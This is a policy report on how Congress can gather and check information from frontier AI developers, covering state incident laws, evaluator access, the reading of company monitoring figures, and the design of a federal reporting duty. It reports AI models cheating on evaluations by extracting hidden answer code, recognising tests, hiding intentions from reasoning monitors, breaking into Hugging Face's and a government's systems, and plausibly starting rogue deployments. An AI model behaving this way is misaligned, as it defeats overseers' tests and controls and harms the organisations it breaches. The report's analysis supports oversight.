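California probably holds the most useful government information on frontier developers. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

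The law exempts these filings from public records requests, but lets the office and the attorney general send incident reports to "the federal government", which presumably includes Congress. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause also covers reports from employees, but it does not mention the summaries about internal use, which the office must restrict to staff who need to know. Those summaries would help Congress most with foresight, but California may decide that it can't share them.

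The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach met none of these tests, and it is not publicly known whether the company filed a report.

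From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical incidents for the state's governor and legislature. The report will combine the incidents and omit the companies' names. Members of Congress can read the public report, but they won't be able to tell whether one developer accounts for most of the incidents. If the total is zero, the definition of a critical incident may be too narrow, and members should consider that before crediting the industry.

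New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports on the largest developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires audits from 2028, which could eventually give Congress independently checked evidence. Congress could lose these sources if it pre-empts the state laws without replacing their reporting requirements.

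State attorneys general are gathering evidence about particular events. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, and his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 1 October. CNA reports that Iowa's Brenna Bird is separately leading a group from 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that wants information from the company. Bird is a Republican, but Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Texas in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The new officeholders could drop the inquiry or pursue it harder, so a committee that wants the answers should contact them in January.

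Congress would be unwise to subpoena a state for its files. In 2016 the House Science Committee subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts over their investigations of ExxonMobil. Both refused, arguing that Congress had no authority to supervise a state investigation, and the committee never took them to court. A written agreement with the state would be more productive. A committee could promise to store the filings securely, limit who reads them and consult the state before publishing anything. A state would probably stop sharing filings with a committee that leaked one.

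### Private and foreign evaluators

Outside evaluators sometimes see information that no government sees, such as the OpenAI transcripts that METR and Redwood Research read. Both their access and what they can say afterwards depend on the developer's agreement. Representative Josh Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He has a stake in this argument because his bill would require government reviews, but the Hugging Face review supports his point about capacity.

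A committee can send an American evaluator a friendly subpoena, but developers might then stop giving evaluators sensitive material, and Congress could lose more than it gained from one set of documents. It would be better to first ask the developer to release the evaluator from its confidentiality terms for a private briefing. A refusal would itself be informative, and only then should the committee use a subpoena.

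The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access. In late 2024 it worked with CAISI's predecessor to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and both bodies published the results. The UK institute still publishes tests of American models, so for now members of Congress may learn more about what these models can do from a British agency than from their own. They cannot demand the institute's unpublished work, but its staff could brief them informally. According to Transformer, the two institutes have an agreement to share research and model testing, so CAISI may already have some of the British findings.

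### Compulsion and embarrassment abroad

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents and information, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. No American agency can do this routinely. The Commission must state the purpose of a request and set a deadline. A company that refuses, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

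OpenAI left four of Casar's 23 questions unanswered with no obvious consequence, but the same omissions in a reply to the European Commission could lead to a large fine. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. It must also keep the answers confidential, so they won't automatically help policymakers in Washington.

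Australia's parliament held a hearing in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into the government's health portal. Australian committees can summon witnesses, but they can't enforce a summons against an executive in San Francisco, so they have to rely more on embarrassment. A developer that hopes to sell to the government may still send someone and apologise. Members can get an account of an incident in their own country this way, but probably not the company's internal records or a list of its incidents elsewhere. Congress has a great advantage because the companies, their executives and most of their records are within its reach.

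### Asking the company for its copies

A committee can get around many of these obstacles by asking a developer for copies of what it has already given to others. The confidentiality rules in SB 53 and the AI Act restrict the governments that receive the filings. They do not stop the company from giving Congress the same documents. A request might read:

> Provide every critical safety incident report, and every summary of a risk assessment of internal use, that your company has sent to the State of California since 1 January 2026. Provide every answer your company has given to the European Commission about a safety incident. Provide the contract with the external auditor hired under the White House accord, and any findings the auditor has delivered. If you have filed no report in one of these categories, say so.

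The company has already written and checked these documents, so it can hardly claim that finding them would be a burden. A request for them is also specific enough to withstand an objection that it is too vague. If California agrees to share its incident reports, staff can compare the two sets to see whether anything is missing.

The last sentence of the request matters because an empty file could mean either that a developer has had no serious incidents or that it reads the definition narrowly. Staff could then ask which incidents the developer considered reporting and why it decided not to. They still wouldn't learn about near misses that nobody thought of reporting.

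## Judging whether an answer can be relied on

A developer can answer a committee truthfully and still leave it with the wrong impression. Staff need to work out what each figure in the answer covers before a member quotes it at a hearing or bases a bill on it.

Some figures that Anthropic published in September are good for practising this kind of judgment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

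### Six checks, in order

| Check | What Anthropic's figures provide | What a committee should ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Is the term defined? | "Blocked" means that the monitor stopped an action in advance | How many blocked actions were dangerous, and how many were false alarms? |
| Is the period complete? | One month, August 2026 | What were the figures for the months before and after? |
| Is there a denominator? | Yes, more than 1 billion decisions | Do they cover every internal system, or only some? |
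| Who measured? | Anthropic, using its own monitor | Who outside the company has tested the monitor, and what did they find? |
| Can anyone else see the records? | Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators | Can they choose which records to read, and can they tell Congress what they find? |
| What does the company not know? | The count leaves out anything the monitor missed | When staff plant a forbidden action as a test, how often does the monitor catch it? |

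A denominator is useful only if legislators know what the company counted, so they need the definition first. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D), or about 12 per cent where AI was driving the research. Ghaffary's article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described this as spending on "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. The figures also came from a single week in July, so a senator would be wrong to cite them as the company's annual record.

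Knowing the total number of transcripts can change how reassuring a monitoring system sounds. A second Anthropic monitor, which reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both figures are right, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people look at roughly one in every one to two million. Nobody could read them all, so this isn't necessarily careless. But when Anthropic tells Congress that it monitors its agents, it mostly means that other AI systems monitor them.

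Who did the measuring matters most when the evidence is opinion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated R&D and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated.

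Companies rarely volunteer what they don't know, so legislators usually have to ask directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes one such case, in which journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model. He still maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human had made the final decision. A committee that heard only the second statement would think the company knew far more than it did.

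### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach. METR tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is not how long a model can keep running.

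METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The test result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
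|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given, as this is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

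A legislator could conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often and that this set of tasks could not measure its ability. METR also judged that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI R&D. This expert opinion is useful, but METR based it partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

The time-horizon estimates cannot show how the model ranks against its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, but the comparison holds only under one scoring rule. The estimates would also make a poor legal threshold. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but covered under the other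 two.

If a committee had asked OpenAI only for the model's time horizon, "11.3 hours" would have been a defensible answer. Staff should ask for the result under each scoring method and for the share of attempts in which the evaluator detected cheating.

Legislators should also find out what the evaluator was free to publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Few evaluators are this frank about their restrictions, so a committee should ask to see the agreement.

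### What it means that Claude "leads" 26 per cent

Anthropic's best-known figure from September is that its Claude model "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The word comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and that no area it measured had reached AL5.

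Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. For example, a model might give too much credit to another model's confident summary.

The figure is decent evidence of a trend. If the same model rated both periods using the same instructions, generous rating alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. A committee should confirm that the model and instructions were the same.

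Routine jobs could make up most of the work Claude leads, so the 26 per cent figure doesn't show that Claude does a quarter of the important thinking, or that Anthropic now develops models 26 per cent faster. Members can't compare the figure with one from OpenAI unless both companies divide up and rate the work in the same way. Outside experts could check Claude's ratings at fairly low cost by rating a random sample of the records without seeing the original ratings, then counting how often they disagree with Claude.

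Other figures from 2026 give very different impressions of how much AI is helping Anthropic:

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 26 per cent | Share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's models did the rating |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–24 | More code does not mean equally more research |
| About 12 times | Employees' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | Quick answers to informal polls |
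| 1.9 times | Growth in models' test scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | The tests favour tasks that are easy to check |

In a note on the code figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure means for research. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

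The last two figures come from a METR investigation published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, computing records, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR called the employees' estimates very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the growth in test scores. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty.

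This is the best public evidence of its kind, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but a committee could still ask to read the full version in confidence.

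The investigation also shows why questions should cover unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. A committee could ask Anthropic for a yes-or-no answer on whether it has, and ask what the framework requires next. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

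### Models that recognise a test

Developers learn how a model behaves partly by testing it in invented situations. Capable models often notice that a situation is artificial, and some mention this in their reasoning. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result may be weak evidence of what it will do in real work. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

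Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it took a real attack for a simulation. A committee should therefore ask how often a model appeared to recognise a test, whether it behaved differently in those runs, and how the test results compare with the company's records of real use.

The second problem is that the reasoning a model writes out before it acts may be unreadable or misleading. Monitors check this text for signs of deception or forbidden plans, which helps only if people can understand the text and it reflects what is driving the model. Training can make the text worse on both counts. When a developer penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out without giving it up. A model may also drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. Marius Hobbhahn told senators that this had already happened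 with an OpenAI model.

METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its reasoning text. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because a company that could spot cheating and concealment would probably spot something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It believes outsiders could not determine whether a model had done so by testing it before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

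A fall in reported misbehaviour could therefore be good or bad news for a legislator. The company should have to say what else changed over the same period, including how it trained the model and how much of the model's reasoning its staff could still read. METR has used this kind of question itself, and according to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its own results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

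A few outsiders have had deeper access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. A committee could not have reached that conclusion from system cards alone.

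### Outside scores for disclosure

Two regular indices compare how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores each company out of 100 on whether it publishes specific facts about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before.

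The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and relies more on judgement. For its summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including information sharing, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Developer | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, July 2026: information sharing | Safety Index, July 2026: overall |
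|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B- | C |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |

Both indices rank Anthropic first and xAI last among these five, which is some evidence that the differences are real. But Congress can't use either index to determine whether what a company published is true. Both also predate the Hugging Face breach, and the Transparency Index assessed models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

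How each team collected its evidence may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile those for Anthropic and xAI. In the Safety Index, reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. Companies can also gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A low grade may therefore partly reflect disagreement with the institute's views.

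The indices are more useful to committees as sources of questions than as rankings. Staff can find an indicator on which one developer disclosed information and another didn't, and ask the second why. The indices also help show whether voluntary disclosure is working. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The Safety Index reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, so when a company cites its safety framework, staff should also ask for the previous version.

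### Congress's own experts

Someone in Congress has to check the answers companies give. Between 1972 and 1995, Congress had a body for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. In its final year the office had about 140 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million, and it had produced some 750 studies. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw it. The new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, when it was also cutting committee staff. Critics said the office's reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board.

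The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of the job. In January 2019 it set up a science and technology team with about 50 staff and plans to reach about 140, roughly the size of the old office. The team writes technology assessments and short explanations for members. GAO can also run practical tests, as in its recent work on chatbots. Its funding is not secure. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, although Congress did not adopt the cut.

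The Congressional Research Service has roughly 600 staff to cover every subject that Congress deals with. It answers members' questions quickly and in confidence, and could take a day or so to explain to a member what a time horizon is. It does not test models or investigate companies.

Fellowships bring technical people into congressional offices, usually for about a year. TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar program for scientists since the 1970s. Fellows can be the only people in an office who have trained a model, but they tend to leave just as they learn how Congress works. Outside funders also pay many of them. Politico reported in 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had helped fund a group of AI fellows in Senate offices. Such fellows may be fair, but a committee would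 be unwise to rely on them to assess an answer from a company that helped fund them.

The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus brings together members interested in AI but adds no experts. According to Lau and colleagues, it has more than two dozen members and is co-chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. House caucuses have no budget, so members' existing staff and contacts will have to do its technical work.

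People who want to rebuild Congress's expertise disagree about where to put it. Some members have tried to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee included $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed the question for Congress that year, instead recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office to advise Congress on science and technology.

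The academy's approach makes sense for long studies because GAO already has the staff and the contacts. A revived office would need a year or two to recruit and might repeat GAO's work. The argument for a separate office is that GAO mainly audits federal programmes, whereas the old office looked ahead at technologies and set out options for Congress. That difference matters for foresight, but giving GAO's team a broader brief would probably be easier than building another agency.

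GAO's reviews are too slow to help a committee that has just received a 40-page reply and has a hearing next week, and the old office was hardly faster. Committees need a few technical staff of their own for that work, employed for several years and paid enough to turn down a developer's offer. Perhaps a dozen people, shared among the committees that question AI companies, could apply the six checks to every answer and decide when to bring in an outside evaluator. They could start with the list of technical questions for developers that METR includes in its *Featured Research*.

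A dozen people could not repeat METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic or read a million transcripts, but they could have noticed the missing incident count in OpenAI's reply to Representative Greg Casar and called the company that afternoon to ask for it.

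## Designing a reporting duty that gives early warning

Even a well-staffed committee can only check answers to questions someone thought to ask. A reporting duty would require developers to send the government certain information without being asked. Congress has never passed one for frontier AI, but the Commerce Department drafted one in 2024, and the draft suggests that a basic version could be simple.

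### The 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can support national defence. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as training, or planning to train, the largest models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

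The rule would have required a company to notify the department every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its security, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model). The company would have had 30 days to answer.

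The rule also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation run in under 12 days at that speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of that speed. Large clusters take much longer than a month to build, so this part of the rule could have given the earliest warning.

The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees.

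The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The department does not appear to have published what the survey found, so it is unclear from this episode whether the reports would have been useful. The episode did show that such a duty is easy to undo without a statute, since one president created it without a vote in Congress and the next ended it the same way.

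The draft also had two gaps that a statute should fill. First, it did not require companies to report to Congress, and the Defense Production Act forbids disclosure of such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Second, the reporting duty began with a training run, so a company could have given a finished model far more freedom internally without having to report the change.

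### Who has to report

| Test | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The company knows it before the run starts | It goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less |
| Spending on AI research | It catches a company that trains many smaller models | Companies can classify costs in different ways |
| Revenue | It is easy to check and exempts small firms | A well-funded company with no product would escape |
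| Capability | It is closest to the actual danger | Someone has to test the model first, and results depend on the method |

In 2024 the threshold of 10^26 operations was above virtually every model in use, so it would have covered the next generation as it arrived. It would have worked less well over time. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with about an eighth of that, and nobody would have to report the new model. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) was among the objections to computing thresholds at the time.

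OpenAI prefers a capability test. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on the company's behalf for "capability-based" regulation of a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Capability is a good reason to impose extra duties on a model, but a poor way to decide who has to report. Test results can depend on the scoring method, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a developer that ran the tests itself could choose a method that kept it exempt.

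A reporting duty would work better if it covered companies rather than individual models. A developer that exceeded either a computing or a spending threshold would report on all its advanced models, including small ones and those it never meant to release. An agency could add a company that was below both thresholds but had built something dangerous.

### What sets off a report

A fixed date is the easiest reporting trigger to enforce, because anyone can see when a report is late. But if something important happens the day after a report, legislators might not hear about it until the next one. A threshold, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability, would prompt a report sooner, but it relies on the company to notice. An incident is the clearest sign of trouble, but it usually comes later than the other two triggers.

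Release dates are a particularly bad trigger for reporting. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system externally. Inside the company, staff keep training a model, connecting it to other systems and making new versions, with no natural point to stop and report.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change in how a company uses its models, whichever comes first. They admit that "significant change" needs a firmer definition. One option they discuss is to require a new report whenever something invalidates the company's previous argument that its use of the model is safe. That is sensible in principle, but the company would be deciding whether its own argument still held.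 A statute should therefore also list a few specific changes that require a new report and leave less room for judgement, such as letting a model alter training code without human review.

It is hard to define which incidents companies must report. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. She expects "critical safety incident" to be similarly hard to define. Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by putting a short list of reportable incidents in the statute, including any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and letting the agency add to the list.

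A law could use all three triggers, with a short quarterly report as the default. A company with nothing new to report could say so in a sentence, as the 2024 rule would have allowed.

### What the report contains

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers report three kinds of information: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. The first includes current and upcoming training runs and would go only to governments. The other two would also go to outside experts and to rival developers that shared their own information. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the proposal is more demanding than most laws since. It covers near misses and cases in which a company's own procedures failed or were not followed.

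Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that strong incentives could quickly increase the number of systems that companies use only internally, which are the systems outside researchers understand least. Charnock and his colleagues think this category is too narrow, because companies also use public models for sensitive work. They would cover any model that does privileged tasks, such as research, writing training data or testing other models. Their definition is better for Congress, because a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face breach from inside an OpenAI test.

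*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest list of measurements, proposing 14 ways to track how far AI systems have taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. It singles out four as candidates for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

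Some of these figures can change before anything goes wrong, while others only record problems that have already occurred. The table combines measures from Chan, Charnock, Kolt and their colleagues.

| Measure | Does it look ahead? | What could mislead Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Size and date of the next training run | Yes, by months | A bigger run does not guarantee a more capable model |
| How far internal models surpass public ones | Yes, it previews what the public may soon get | The company chooses the tests |
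| Share of computing power that internal models use | Yes, it can show research moving to AI | Priorities can shift for other reasons |
| Computing's share of research spending | Yes, but slowly | A rise in chip prices raises it too |
| Actions a model may take without approval | Yes, it shows what an error could reach | Staff may ignore the written list |
| Share of changes to training code that a human expert reviews | Yes, a fall warns of weaker supervision | A quick glance may count as a review |
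| Attempts to subvert research, and other near misses | Partly, since no harm has occurred yet | A company that looks harder finds more |
| Defects that reached finished work | Mostly not | Some defects take years to surface |
| Deaths, damage and break-ins | No | A low count may reflect luck |

Under the spending measure, a company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers has a computing share of 80 per cent. If its spending on computing doubles to $16 billion while its payroll stays the same, the share rises to about 89 per cent. The increase could mean that AI systems are doing more of the research, or only that the company bought more chips. A fall in human review at the same time would make the first explanation more likely, and Chan and colleagues stress that their measures work best in combination.

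Headcount is a less useful warning of automation than legislators might expect, because researchers may become more valuable while machines still depend on them for direction. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needed almost none.

Congress should focus on the information companies are least likely to volunteer. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results as low in sensitivity, and developers already publish them. They rate the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals strategy. A company's report might show that a model recommended the next training run and managers approved it with few changes.

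Charnock and his colleagues accept that companies may resist a long list, so they name four priorities. Companies would report how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training code a human expert reviews. The first and last are good warning signs. Companies would mostly answer the other two by describing their policies, and Congress already has many such descriptions. A count of near misses, with the number of runs that staff or monitors checked, would be more useful than those two.

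No one has settled what Congress should do with the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no agreed level at which such metrics indicate excessive risk and a company must stop. A reporting law can start without a fixed limit. It could require the agency to investigate any sharp change, such as a doubling of the share of unreviewed code in a quarter, and leave limits until several quarters of data are available.

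### What the companies have offered

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for federal rules that include incident reporting. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reproduces with her critique, would require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the company could have argued that its own proposal did not cover the break-in.

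Its September proposal is better. Lehane wants companies to promptly notify affected parties in writing when a model under development or evaluation bypasses another organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but companies would notify the victim, not the government, and would not have to report failed attempts. He also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but says the company is still working out which ones.

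The June blueprint goes further towards early warning by calling for periodic outside assessments of progress towards recursive self-improvement and of highly capable internal deployments, with the findings sent to CAISI. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure that progress, and that CAISI would develop one with the companies being measured. Her concern is valid, but a law could start with cruder measures, such as computing budgets and review rates, while CAISI developed a better one.

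Anthropic (2026) published its own framework in June and says it is more confident in some parts than others. According to Coin Insider, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed compulsory outside audits of models above a computing threshold, along with prompt incident reports. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal one.

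Both companies have an interest in how Congress writes the rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. A federal law on that model would be easier to pass, but if it required only what the companies already publish, Congress would learn little from it.

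### How soon a report is due

How often developers should report depends on how fast their models change. One rough guide is the length of task the models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this length doubles roughly every four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

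Growth over any period equals two raised to the number of doublings in that period. With a four-month doubling time, growth is a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reports (0.75 doublings), 8 over a year (3 doublings), and about 23 over an 18-month delay before a law takes effect (4.5 doublings).

Other estimates are quite different. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

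| Doubling time | Growth between quarterly reports | Growth between annual reports | Growth over an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 17 times | 71 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figures for some recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend could also slow, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

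Even so, annual reports look too slow on every row. If models could do eight hours' work at the time of one report, the middle row implies they could do 64 hours' work, or eight working days, by the next. With quarterly reports, the figure at the next report would be about 13 hours.

Quarterly reports can still come too late. Under the 2024 rule, a company that decided on 16 April to start a training run the next day would not have had to report it until 15 July. Even if the department had sent its questions at once, the answers could have arrived as late as 14 August, almost four months after the run began. A company should instead give notice before it starts a large run and report significant changes within days.

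A two-stage report makes sense for incidents. The developer would send a short notice within 72 hours, stating what it knew and what it did not, and a full account within 30 days. The clock has to start when the developer discovers the incident, but the notice should also give the date the incident occurred. The notices would then show if a developer repeatedly discovered incidents months late.

The delay before a law takes effect may matter more than any of these intervals. The cyber-incident law shows how long that delay can be when Congress leaves the main definitions to an agency. Congress could instead write the first version of the form into the statute, have it take effect within 60 days, and let the agency improve it later.

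### Who receives it, and how Congress gets a copy

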